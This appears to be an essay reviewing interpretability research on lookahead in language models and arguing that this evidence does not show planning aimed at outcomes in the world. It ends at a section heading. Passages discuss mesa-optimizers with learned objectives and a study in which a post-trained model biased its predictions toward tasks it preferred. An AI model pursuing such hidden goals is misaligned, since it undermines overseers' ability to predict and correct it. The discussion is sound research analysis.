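# Why evidence of lookahead in language models does not yet show planning over outcomes in the world

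## What lookahead means and what a plan can be aimed at

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Lookahead is information inside the model, at a given point in the text, about tokens beyond the next one. Researchers have found a good deal of it. For example, a model writing a rhyming couplet can represent the rhyme word before it writes the line that ends with it, and that representation can affect the earlier words in the line.

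Many people call it planning when a language model picks a rhyme word before writing the line that ends with it, and in one sense it is. The model's target is a piece of the text itself, whereas a person planning a journey aims at a state of affairs, such as being in another city, and picks actions for what they will bring about. Evidence of lookahead does not show whether a language model ever picks its words for what they will do in the world.

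### How a transformer writes

Almost all large language models are transformers, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calls the standard architecture for building them. Text enters a transformer as tokens, and a rare word may take several. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, needs four for "Colosseum", according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026).

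The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes that vector up through a stack of layers. The vector at one token position and one layer is a hidden state. Each layer adds something to the vector it receives. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, set this out as a sum. If $x_{\ell}(t)$ stands for the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, then

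$$x_{\ell}(t) = x_{\ell-1}(t) + u_{\ell}(t) + v_{\ell,1}(t) + v_{\ell,2}(t) + \dots$$

Here $u$ comes from a small network that works on that position alone, and each $v$ comes from one attention head. Attention moves information between positions. A head forms a query at the current position, compares it with a key at each position it can read, and returns a mixture of the contents of those positions, weighted by how well each key matches the query. It can read only its own position and earlier ones. So any information about later words in the hidden state at "please" must come from the text so far and the model's trained weights.

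After the top layer, the model converts the hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The system picks one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Hidden states at earlier positions remain available to later positions through attention, which is how a plan formed early in a sentence could influence a word near its end.

The weights come mostly from pre-training, in which an algorithm adjusts them until the model gives high probability to each next token in a huge body of recorded text. The model's input during this training is the recorded text instead of its own output, which is called teacher forcing. Developers then usually add post-training, which strengthens the kinds of response they prefer and turns a predictor of documents into an assistant.

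### Probes, steering and patching

Researchers use three main methods to find out what hidden states carry.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a given fact off a model's hidden states. To look for lookahead, one could collect the hidden states at "please" from a few thousand conversations, label each by whether "window" appears three tokens later, train the probe on some of them and test it on the rest. If the probe succeeds, the hidden states contain the information, but the model may not use it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the method's standing problems, because probes detect correlations, which need not be causes. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives two examples, a model that always writes the same token and one that counts 0, 2, 4, 6. A probe could probably predict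 many tokens ahead in either case, though neither task requires planning.

Steering means adding a chosen vector to a hidden state and letting the model write on. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, obtain the vector by subtraction. They average the hidden states at one position over prompts of one kind, $C_1$, do the same for prompts of another kind, $C_2$, and take

$$s = m\,(\bar{x}_{C_2} - \bar{x}_{C_1})$$

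with the multiplier $m$ set to 1.5. They add the result at a single token. If the model then writes the later word that the vector stands for, the hidden state at that token has a causal route to the later word. The vector is the researchers' own, though, and somewhat larger than the natural difference between the two kinds of prompt, so a successful steer proves what the hidden state can do to the output more firmly than what it does on an ordinary day.

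Activation patching replaces a hidden state from one run with the hidden state from another. In Lincroft and colleagues' example, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher then reruns the Colosseum prompt with one hidden state replaced by its counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes to "Paris", that hidden state was enough, in that setting, to produce the behaviour. If the answer doesn't change, the information that matters is somewhere else.

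Steering and patching give stronger evidence than a probe because researchers intervene on the model and observe the effect, but the effect they observe is still on the output text.

### From lookahead to planning

Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for using the word "planning", which require more than a readable future token. In forward planning, an early representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the same representation causes the model to choose words in between that make the later word fit. In their example, "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may well represent "Austin" after reading "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". That would be forward planning, but it would count as backward planning only if the representation also caused the model to write "is". This is unlikely, because predicting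 "is" doesn't require knowing the capital.

Maar and colleagues divide planning in nearly the same way and call its targets "goal tokens". In both definitions, the target is a word, or a concept that will appear as words. These are good definitions of planning within a text, but a model can fully meet them without aiming at anything outside the text.

### The text target and the world target

Suppose a model is running in a hot room, where someone reads its words on a screen. The text so far is a conversation about the heat, and the model writes "please open the window".

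The sentence may have a text target, meaning that the plan's end point is a property of the text to be written. Conversations about hot rooms tend to lead to a request, usually about a window, and this sentence completes the dialogue as expected. Producing it may still involve real planning. The hidden state at "please" may already represent "window", and this may make "open" more probable than "pass" or "bring". The model would then be planning both forward and backward, and the plan would end at the word "window".

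Or the sentence may have a world target, a state of affairs outside the text that the words serve to bring about. Here that is an open window. A world target needs three parts:

- a representation of the state in question, a window that is shut and could be open;
- a model of how words would affect that state, for instance that a person will read the request, can reach the latch and will probably oblige;
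- selection of words by that predicted effect, so that "please open the window" wins over "what a warm evening" because the window is then more likely to end up open.

A model with a text target favours a continuation $w$ because $P(w \mid \text{text so far})$ is high, or because $w$ has some feature such as a rhyme, whereas a model with a world target, such as an open window, favours $w$ because $P(\text{window open} \mid w \text{ written})$ is high.

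The selection makes the difference, and it is also the hardest part to observe. A probe might well find that the hidden states encode the window as shut. That would be a world model, an internal representation of how things stand, but a system can have one without aiming at anything. The model may also know what follows from a polite request and answer correctly when asked. It could use that knowledge to choose words by their effects, but having the knowledge does not show that it does so.

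The words on the screen are the same in either case, and this is no coincidence. Much of the recorded text comes from people who did want windows open and who had learned which words get windows opened. A model that reproduces the pattern of their choices will write effective requests without predicting any effect at all. (More generally, any rule for choosing words by their consequences also amounts to some probability distribution over texts.)

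Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, quote a story continued by a model that had only been pre-trained. Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, and the continuation has him write a lukewarm reference. They argue that producing this requires modeling what both people believe and want. By the same reasoning, a model that writes a shrewd speaker's lines in the hot room may have to work out which words would get the window open. Even a system that picks its words for plausibility could therefore be running much of the computation needed to reach an outcome.

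If the prompt instead describes the speaker as a guest too shy ever to ask for anything, a model with a text target writes "no, no, I'm quite comfortable", because a shy guest would say that, and the window stays shut. A model aiming to get the window opened has a reason to write something else.

### Why the difference matters

The distinction matters because training a network to do one thing may produce a system inside it that pursues another. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) gave the best-known statement of this problem in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They define an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. The definition depends on this internal process rather than on behaviour, so a bottle cap is not an optimizer even though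 it keeps water in a bottle, because its human designer did the searching. Training is also a search, over possible settings of a network's weights. If it happens to find a network that performs a search of its own, they call that network a mesa-optimizer and its objective the mesa-objective. Nobody specifies the mesa-objective, which is whatever objective happened to produce good scores in training.

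Their example is a network trained to reach the doors of mazes in which every door is red. In those mazes, "go to the door" and "go to the red thing" earn the same score. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the network may navigate just as skillfully, but to a red object instead of a door.

Could training on prediction produce such a system? Hubinger and colleagues wrote mainly about reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards for its actions, but two of their arguments reach text prediction as well. One concerns variety. Suppose training can apply a total amount $P$ of optimization, measured in bits, across $N$ situations that each call for a different solution. Making a network able to do $x$ bits of searching for itself costs $f(x)$ of that total, and what remains is spread over all the situations. The best $x$ is then

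$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

As the number of situations $N$ grows, each one's share of direct tuning shrinks towards zero, while the network's own search helps fully in every situation. They call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. Still, recorded human writing is about as varied as training data gets. They also argue that predicting what humans will do might require a process resembling human judgement, "complete with internal motives for making one decision over another". Nearly everything a language model trains on is something a human did.

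The same paper also gives reasons to expect less search. Developers use far more computation to train a network than to run it once, which favours good rules of thumb learned during training over search during a run. Pressure to finish quickly also favours rules of thumb, and a transformer has only a fixed number of layers in which to compute each token.

Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer covers both text targets and world targets, and they did not separate the two. A network that searched through candidate line endings and kept the one that rhymed would qualify as a mesa-optimizer, though it would pose almost no danger. They were most concerned about optimizers with objectives that "generalize to the real world". Their closest example of a world target is a network that predicts the outcomes of possible plans and searches for those leading to a preferred outcome. Finding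 search inside a language model would therefore leave open whether its target was text or an outcome in the world.

Seven years later the question is still open, and post-training has made it more pressing. Marks and colleagues define agency, roughly, as having preferences about future states, reasoning about the consequences of actions, and acting to bring about the preferred states. This is close to the three parts of a world target. They describe a range of views on where any such agency in an AI assistant would reside, from the network being like an operating system that simulates an assistant character and has no aims itself, to it being an alien creature, the "shoggoth" of internet jokes, that plays the assistant for its own purposes. They are unsure which view is closest to the truth. Anthropic, which published their essay, describes the open question as whether post-training also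 gives models "goals beyond plausible text generation".

An experiment by Marks and colleagues shows how hard the evidence is to interpret. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message that promised a harmless probability problem if a coin came up heads and a request for help with mass poisoning if it came up tails. The message broke off just before the result. The model continued with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across fifty variants, it consistently favoured whichever result led to the task it preferred, while the version from before post-training split about evenly. Post-training had therefore shifted the model's predictions towards its preferences, which counts against the idea that an assistant only predicts recorded text. But the coin toss existed only in the text, and Marks and colleagues list three possible explanations without choosing among them: the model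 may have preferences that reach beyond the assistant character, it may have learned to expect stories in which things go the assistant's way, or the character's traits may carry over into text that is not in its voice.

### What a study has to show

A study may be excellent evidence of lookahead without being evidence for or against a plan aimed at an outcome in the world. This is true when a plan aimed at the text would explain the whole result and the experiment did not vary any outcome outside the text.

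*Goal Encoding in LLMs*, published in November 2026, asks whether language models have goals. Sen Sharma and colleagues count an internal state as a goal if it forms before the action, can lead to the same end by different means, and lasts while the action is under way. They gave Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for writing code, 253 prompts that each listed two to four small programming jobs, such as checking a list for palindromes. Using 122 attention heads, they could get the model to describe its next job in plain English three tokens before the code for that job began, and the description was correct more than 90 percent of the time. When they moved the same internal signal into a half-written program in another language, the model wrote code for the transplanted job about 87 percent of the time. The model kept retrieving the goal from the instructions and did not seem to store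 it from token to token. When the researchers altered what a wider set of 250 heads read from the instructions, the model switched jobs in about 94 percent of cases.

This is causal evidence for something more abstract than a stored next word, since the same signal yields different tokens in Python and in C++. But a plan aimed only at producing text would explain all of it. The prompt describes a piece of code, and the plan is complete once the model has written that code. A second language model judged whether the code matched the description, so the score did not depend on what the program would do for anyone who ran it.

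Observing a model's behaviour in an environment does not by itself show whether it plans over outcomes in the world. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the open model GPT-OSS-20B move through small mazes one step at a time. They argue that behaviour alone is a poor guide to goals, because a system may fail for lack of skill or succeed for reasons other than the apparent one. In mazes with a key but no door for it to open, the model almost always reached the exit, yet it picked up the useless key in 17 percent of runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves went towards the key. The model may have had some pull towards keys as such, or it may have been following a convention of written puzzles, in which keys are there to be collected. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, because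 the model saw each maze as text, so any change to the maze also changed the text.

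## Decoding upcoming words from a model's hidden states

Researchers can look for lookahead by taking a hidden state from partway through a text and trying to recover from it what the model wrote afterwards. They have recovered the next few tokens, the topic of the next paragraph, and the rough length of an entire answer. These studies mostly read the hidden states without changing what the model writes. They establish that lookahead is common, but some researchers also call it planning, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

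### The next few tokens

GPT-J-6B, an open model from 2021, continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New" and then "York". The hidden state at "in" has to carry information about "New", because that is the next token. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested whether it also carries information about "York".

*Future Lens* first used linear maps trained to turn a hidden state into the model's prediction one, two or three positions later. It then used activation patching, moving the hidden state into a run with a generic prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", to see whether the model would still write "New York City". The most successful version replaced the generic prompt with ten vectors trained to make the model reproduce the original continuation.

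Using this learned prompt with a hidden state from the middle layers recovered the token after next more than 48 percent of the time. A simple table of the token that usually follows each token was right 20.1 percent of the time. The hidden state therefore holds information about more than the next token.

However, the 48 percent comes only from positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. The run with the transplanted state also receives the correct tokens in between, so "New" is already in its context when it predicts "York". The method works best where the continuation is highly predictable. It succeeded 26 percent of the time where the model's confidence in its next token was below 30 percent, and 95 percent of the time where it was above 90 percent. Pal and colleagues did not call any of this planning.

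### The next paragraph

Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *ParaScopes*, defined planning by their method of detecting it. By their definition, a model plans at the scale of a paragraph if someone can decode information about the paragraph before the model writes it. They had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, generate up to a million texts, and saved its hidden states at the blank line between paragraphs.

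They decoded the hidden states at the blank line in two ways. First, they copied the states into an otherwise empty prompt and let the model continue writing. Second, they trained a linear map from the states to a vector that a separate program, SONAR, could turn into text. They then measured how close each decoded passage came to the real next paragraph, using a similarity score on which identical texts get 1. The copied states scored 0.43 on average and the linear map 0.55, about as well as a model that saw the first five tokens of the real paragraph, which scored 0.50. A model given no context scored 0.20, and one given the whole preceding text scored 0.82.

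Most of that information was about the subject. A second language model judged that 76 percent of the linear map's passages were in the right general field or closer, but that only 3 percent shared supporting facts with the real paragraph. The copied states did better on facts, at 15 percent, but worse on subject. When Pochinkov and colleagues tried to decode an outline of the entire text from the end of the prompt, they recovered the general subject fairly often but little else.

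They also looked at when the information appears, using another open model, Gemma-2-9B, and pairs of paragraphs on unrelated topics, such as blockchain followed by Mayan architecture. Across twenty pairs, similarity to the second topic averaged 0.12 just before the blank line between paragraphs, 0.48 at the blank line and 0.65 just after it. They describe the model as "relatively myopic" because information about the next paragraph seems to appear only when the model reaches it.

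Much of this has a simpler explanation than a plan. The prompts for the million texts gave a title and a list of topics, so the model had often already read the subject of the next paragraph. A model starting from nothing is an easy baseline to beat because it has no access to that prompt. Another paragraph from the same text would have been a harder baseline. Pochinkov and colleagues also point out that similarity scores of this type give extra weight to the opening words of a passage, and the hidden state at the blank line has to encode the first of those words anyway.

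### A whole response

The boldest claims come from Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*. They stopped a model when it had read the prompt and had not yet written anything, and trained a probe to predict some attribute of the coming response. In their notation, $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $H_x$ the hidden state at the end of the prompt, and $g$ a rule that extracts the attribute, for example by counting tokens. The probe $h_\theta$ learns the mapping

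$$h_\theta(H_x) \to g(y)$$

If its predictions are "non-trivial", they conclude that the model exhibits response planning.

Researchers trained probes on models' hidden states to predict six attributes: the length of the response, the number of steps in a mathematical solution, the animal that appears in a story, the option chosen in a multiple-choice question after an explanation, whether an answer would be correct, and whether the model's verdict on a factual claim would match the truth. The main experiments covered eight open models with seven or eight billion parameters. For Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the rank correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.85 for length and 0.82 for the number of steps, where 1 is a perfect ordering. On prompts from a different collection, these fell to 0.64 and 0.66. The probes for the other four attributes beat random guessing, including on new collections.

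Random guessing is a weak baseline for the probe. One of Dong and colleagues' prompts, "Why are oceans important to the global ecosystem?", obviously calls for a long answer, and a person who had never seen the model could say so. To show that the hidden state contains a plan, the probe should beat a good guess from the prompt's wording. Dong and colleagues observe that some attributes are hard to read in the early layers, and they infer that the later layers must be computing something. This is probably right, but the early layers at the last position don't yet contain much information from the rest of the prompt, so the later layers may be computing a summary of the question.

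When Dong and colleagues asked the models to estimate the length of their own answers, the untuned models did no better than chance and the tuned ones only slightly better. They take this to mean that the models hold plans they cannot report. It could equally mean that the probe itself estimates the length, using cues about the prompt that the model never combines into a length.

They also tracked two attributes through the response. The probes did well at the start, worse in the middle and better again near the end. They interpret the dip as a phase in which the model attends to local wording. But they trained these probes on hidden states from the end of the prompt, and the same information may take a different form by the middle of a sentence.

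### Text that is predictable from its beginning

Hanna and Ameisen's two counterexamples, mentioned earlier, show the basic problem. For the model that always writes the same token, a probe would be right even if it were given random numbers instead of hidden states, because the answer never changes.

A model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 needs the current number and the rule of adding two to get from 4 to 6, so its hidden state at 4 has to identify the 4. A probe trained on enough of these sequences will learn that this state is followed by an 8 two places later and a 10 three places later. Its predictions will be correct, but they come from an association the probe has learned. At 4, the model has not computed the 8 and does not need it yet.

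The same thing can happen wherever the rest of a text follows from its beginning. Dong and colleagues had their models always pick the most probable token, which makes the entire response a fixed function of the prompt, $y = F(x)$. Every attribute of the response is then a function of the prompt as well:

$$g(y) = g(F(x))$$

A hidden state that recorded the prompt perfectly, and contained nothing else, would in this sense determine everything the model was going to write, and a powerful enough probe could predict it. Real hidden states are not perfect records and real probes are small, but a probe can predict many attributes of the response from a rough summary of the prompt. In one of the multiple-choice questions, Sammy wanted to go where the people were, and "populated areas" is an option. If a probe can read the answer from the hidden state, that shows that the model has understood the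 question, but not whether it has arranged its explanation to lead to that answer.

### What the probe works out for itself

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to tell how much of a probe's success is its own doing. They worked with ELMo, an early language model, and a standard exercise in which the probe labels each word with one of 45 grammatical categories. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random category. If "dog" draws category 17, it is 17 in every sentence. Nothing about English makes it so, and a probe can succeed only by recognising the word and memorising its label. They call the gap between the two scores selectivity:

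$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}$$

A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 percent on the real categories and 92.8 percent on the random ones, a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2 and 71.2 percent, a selectivity of 26.0 points. Judged on the real categories alone, the two probes would have seemed equally informative. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the larger probe scored slightly higher on the random labels than on the real ones.

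Dong and colleagues' probes were also networks with one hidden layer, of up to 1,024 units. But their accuracy levelled off at between 8 and 32 units, depending on the attribute, and Hewitt and Liang found that shrinking a probe to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Small probes that also work on new collections of prompts are unlikely to rely on memorisation alone.

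Control tasks are still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, recommends caution when selectivity is low, because the probe may be relying on spurious features. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to current models. Its probes predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will work when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well just by telling early states from late ones. To rule this out, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 of the real probes they tested beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

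Lookahead studies could use this design by comparing only prompts that call for answers of similar length, or only paragraphs from texts on the same subject.

Testing probes on random labels has its own weaknesses. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that used a prompt to extract information from a language model scored 74.48 percent on random grammatical labels, less than 20 points below its score on the real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, though other tests suggested the opposite. The researchers came to doubt that success on random labels must come entirely from the probe. Their doubt is relevant to *Future Lens*, whose best results also came from a learned prompt and could draw on all of GPT-J for decoding.

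High selectivity also doesn't rule out that a probe succeeds because the prompt makes the upcoming text predictable. If the prompt asks for an article on Mayan architecture, the hidden state at a paragraph break may well encode that topic in a form that any linear probe can decode. The probe would then pass every control by detecting the subject of the prompt.

### Information that the model does not use

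In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), researchers trained some models on tasks that depended on a grammatical property, such as a verb's tense or whether its subject was singular, and others on tasks that did not. Probes detected the property about equally well in both cases. The models had retained the property, or enough information to reconstruct it, even when their task did not require it.

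A probe may decode a later word from a hidden state that doesn't help produce that word. The model could instead work out the word from the text available when it reaches that point. Testing whether the hidden state contributes requires an intervention, and when Maar and colleagues intervened in their work on rhymes, they were able to change the later word. A probe also can't show whether the model computed the information early for use in predicting later tokens (pre-caching) or because it was useful for the next token anyway (breadcrumbs).

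### The animal in the story

Hanna and Ameisen ran such a test on one of Dong and colleagues' six attributes. They took the opening sentences of 1,000 children's stories, asked several models to continue each with one sentence introducing a new animal, and kept the cases with the four most common animals. Then they trained a probe to predict the animal from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the probe scored between 0.6 and 0.7 in every layer but the first, on a measure where 1 is perfect. This is close to what Dong and colleagues found with the same model. Two of the Qwen-3 models came near 0.6, and the others stayed below 0.5.

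Next they used activation patching. They paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal, and copied the hidden state at the second prompt's last token into the last token of the first. They did this at every layer at once, so whatever the probe had been reading there now came from the other story.

Every model tested switched to the second story's animal in fewer than 10 percent of cases, and in more than 70 percent the animal didn't change. The intervention worked somewhat better on Llama-3 than on the others. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge this because Llama-3 was the only one of Dong and colleagues' models that they tried.

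They also looked at the sentences. In one, Mia and her father are polishing the car when "a small, curious fox" runs into the garage. Many animals are small and curious, and nothing before the word "fox" prepares for a fox in particular, so there is no sign of backward planning either.

This is good evidence against a plan stored at the end of the prompt, where Dong and colleagues had looked for it, but weaker evidence against a plan of any kind. At every later step, the model could still attend to the rest of the first prompt, including the opening of the story. If the choice of animal depended on several positions together, replacing one of them might have little effect. The experiment also did not test the other five attributes, and some of them, such as response length, might respond differently to the same treatment.

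Dong and colleagues published before this criticism appeared, but the conference version of their paper anticipates part of it. They discuss a model that must answer yes or no in the language of the question. A probe could tell "oui" from "yes" by detecting French, even if the model had not decided anything. To exclude such shortcuts, they define planning as encoding a long-term attribute that does not follow from the next token, and they wrote their prompts to fit this definition, for example by asking for an analysis before the answer. The first word of the response then doesn't reveal the attribute, but the prompt still can.

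Dong and colleagues count information as a plan if it is present, whether or not it affects the output, so their measurements are consistent with Hanna and Ameisen's result. But they also write that their probes provide "strong evidence" that models plan part of their response in advance, which most readers will take to mean that the plan influences what follows. Dong and colleagues list that influence among the questions for future research. Pochinkov and colleagues also leave the causal role of their signals undecided, and they warn that a complex enough probe may infer plans that are not there.

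### What the labels leave out

Suppose someone overcame all these difficulties and built a perfect probe for the hot-room example. The probe decodes "open the window" from the hidden state at "please", it passes every control, and patching confirms that the model uses the information. This would be excellent evidence of a plan for the sentence. But the probe's training labels would all have the form $g(y)$, where $y$ is text, so they would not record whether the window opened afterwards.

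Two of Dong and colleagues' attributes depend on facts outside the response, but neither captures what the response might bring about. Labeling an answer as correct, for example, requires an answer key. The key was fixed before the model wrote anything, and no choice of words could alter it, so the label only records how the text compares with the key. Probes for upcoming moves in Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks, also don't capture effects on the world when the moves are only written down, not carried out.

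If a model planning toward a particular text and a model planning toward an outcome in the world write the same words, the labels for a probe that decodes upcoming words are the same for both models, and a perfect probe is 100% accurate on both.

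## Training experiments: does a model prepare for later tokens?

Probes and patching don't show how information about later tokens got into a hidden state. Training scores a language model only on predicting the next token, so it isn't obvious why the model would learn to carry anything more than that prediction needs.

In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) tried to distinguish two possible explanations: pre-caching, where the model computes something only because it will help with later tokens, and breadcrumbs, where information useful for the next token also happens to help with later ones.

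Pre-caching and breadcrumbs can look the same in a trained model. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a 2023 blog post, gives the example of a model that reads "The Eiffel Tower" and immediately retrieves facts about the tower, such as its location, although the next word is almost certainly "is". This could be pre-caching, or it could be a breadcrumb, since some texts continue with "in Paris" and the location might therefore help a little with predicting the next word. To distinguish the two, Wu and colleagues trained models that had no incentive to pre-cache and measured how much worse these models predicted text.

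### How a later loss reaches an earlier position

Take a training text of three tokens: "open", "the", "window". At the first position the model reads "open" and has to predict "the". At the second it reads "the" and has to predict "window". Let $x_1, x_2, x_3$ be the tokens and $h_1$ the hidden states at the first position. The loss is the sum of two penalties, each larger when the model gave the correct token a lower probability:

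$$L = \underbrace{-\log P(x_2 \mid h_1)}_{\ell_1} \; \underbrace{-\,\log P(x_3 \mid h_1, x_2)}_{\ell_2}$$

The second penalty depends on $h_1$ because attention lets the second position read the hidden states at the first. The gradient, which tells the training algorithm how to adjust the model, therefore has two parts at the first position:

$$\frac{dL}{dh_1} = \frac{\partial \ell_1}{\partial h_1} + \frac{\partial \ell_2}{\partial h_1}$$

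The $\ell_1$ term pushes $h_1$ towards whatever helps predict "the". The $\ell_2$ term pushes it towards whatever helps predict "window" one step later. When the two conflict, training produces a compromise. So a model can learn to prepare for later tokens even though each term penalizes errors on only one next token.

For longer texts, Wu and colleagues write $\theta_i$ for the weights as used at position $i$ and $\ell_j$ for the average loss at position $j$. A transformer uses the same weights $\theta$ everywhere, but separating them by position shows where each part of the gradient comes from:

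$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_i \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_i + \sum_i \sum_{j>i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j$$

The single sum is the effect of each position's computation on its own prediction, and the double sum is the effect of that computation on later predictions. Myopic training removes the double sum. Later positions can still use earlier hidden states, but the gradient can't flow back through them, so training never adjusts those states to improve later predictions.

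The weights $\tilde\theta$ of a myopic model satisfy

$$\tilde\theta \in \arg\min_\theta \sum_i \ell_i(\tilde\theta, \dots, \tilde\theta, \theta)$$

Here the last argument is the weights at the current position, and the other arguments are the weights that produce the past which that position reads. No other weights would make better predictions at that position from the same past. Wu and colleagues proved that myopic training reaches weights with this property under certain conditions, including a strongly convex loss. A transformer's loss is not strongly convex, so the proof is a guide to what their experiments approximate.

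They then define two quantities. The myopia gap is the extra loss of the best myopic model compared with the best model of any kind:

$$\text{myopia gap} = \min_{\tilde\theta \text{ myopic}} \ell(\tilde\theta) - \min_\theta \ell(\theta)$$

If the gap is small, breadcrumbs are enough to predict the text nearly as well. But a particular model might still pre-cache heavily, losing accuracy on the present token and gaining about as much on later ones. The local myopia bonus tests for this in a trained model with weights $\theta^*$:

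$$\hat c(\theta^*) = \max_\theta \sum_i \big[\ell_i(\theta^*, \dots, \theta^*) - \ell_i(\theta^*, \dots, \theta^*, \theta)\big]$$

The researchers freeze the trained model and train a second network that reads the frozen model's earlier hidden states and only has to predict the next token. If the second network predicts that token much better than the original does, the original was giving up accuracy on it to prepare for later tokens.

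### Tasks that require preparation

Wu and colleagues first built a task that a small transformer could hardly do without pre-caching. Each position $n$ receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. The correct answer is

$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1 - z_n)\,x_n$$

The model only has to copy $x_n$ when the switch is off, but has to sum $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers when it is on. The easy way for a two-layer network to do this is to compute $\sin(10x_n)$ in the first layer as each number arrives, then collect the ten stored values in the second. The alternative is to compute all ten sines in a single layer. The value $\sin(10x_n)$ never helps with the answer at position $n$, so computing it there is pre-caching by definition.

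At $p = 0.01$, the ordinary model had a normalised loss of 0.096 and the myopic model 1.10. A model that always answers zero would score 1.26, so the myopic model had learned very little. At three higher values of $p$, the ordinary model's loss was between 0.003 and 0.016 and the myopic model's between 0.97 and 1.26. Training taught the ordinary model to compute the sines even at $p = 0.01$, where about 90 percent of them are never needed ($0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$).

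Probes detected $\sin(10x_n)$ in the ordinary model after the first layer. This is a rare case where a linear probe could not have computed the value from $x_n$ on its own, because the correlation between the two is practically zero.

Wu and colleagues also trained the GPT-2 architecture to multiply whole numbers. The ordinary model got 99 percent of the products exactly right when multiplying a four-digit number by an eight-digit one, compared with 26 percent for the myopic model. The researchers then padded numbers of up to five digits with zeros. The extra zeros are trivial to predict, so a model can use those positions for other computation. More padding improved the ordinary model's accuracy but reduced the myopic model's, which fell from 39 to 5 percent on pairs of five-digit numbers when the padded length went from five to ten digits.

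So transformers do learn to prepare for later tokens when a task requires it. In the sine task, though, the model prepares a value it may use later, not a plan. The numbers are random, and when the model stores a sine, it has no information about whether the switch setting will make that sine necessary.

### Ordinary text

To measure how much pre-caching happens in ordinary text, Wu and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 from scratch on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens each. They compared four versions by cross-entropy, the average prediction loss per token.

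| Version | What differs | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Standard training | 3.28 |
| Myopic | Later losses can't adjust earlier hidden states | 3.40 |
| Locally myopic | Reads the frozen ordinary model's earlier states, predicts only the next token | 3.26 |
| No earlier states | Can't read earlier positions | 5.33 |

The myopia gap is 0.12 and the local myopia bonus is 0.02. Reading earlier positions improves the ordinary model's cross-entropy by 2.05. The myopic model, which never learned to prepare for later tokens, achieves 1.93 of that improvement, or 94 percent. Wu and colleagues conclude that a model of this size relies mostly on breadcrumbs.

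This seems right, but the gap is not negligible. A cross-entropy of 3.28 corresponds to choosing among about 27 equally likely tokens, and 3.40 to choosing among about 30. The bonus of 0.02 is also best read as a minimum, because it is defined by the best possible second network and the researchers had only the one they trained. The myopic model predicted better than the ordinary one at the very start of a text but soon fell behind. This is a small sign of a trade-off, and it makes sense if the ordinary model uses some of its capacity at early tokens to prepare for later ones.

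They then tested larger models, using open models from the Pythia family with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million parameters up, the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with model size. They write that the larger models are "planning for the future" in a way that small ones cannot.

The Pythia evidence is weaker than the GPT-2 evidence because Wu and colleagues did not train these models from scratch. They took published models that had already gone through ordinary training and trained them on another 10 million passages (640 million tokens), using either ordinary or myopic training. Myopic training stops maintaining whatever preparation a model has learned, and this may be too little data for the model to learn a substitute. Part of the gap could therefore come from switching methods, and larger models may have more preparation to lose. The measured gap could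 also be too small, if the myopic models kept some of their old preparation.

The trend with model size is probably real. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* describes informal experiments at Conjecture, an AI safety company, with four ordinary and four myopic transformers from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Myopic training barely reduced the performance of the smallest model, and the reduction grew with model size. The post gives no figures and includes a caution against treating this as strong evidence, but the results agree with those from Pythia.

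Even so, preparing for later tokens shapes a model less than predicting the next one. Wu and colleagues measured both parts of the gradient in Pythia-410M at points throughout its training, and the part from each position's own prediction was always larger than the part from later predictions.

### Where a feature gets its training signal

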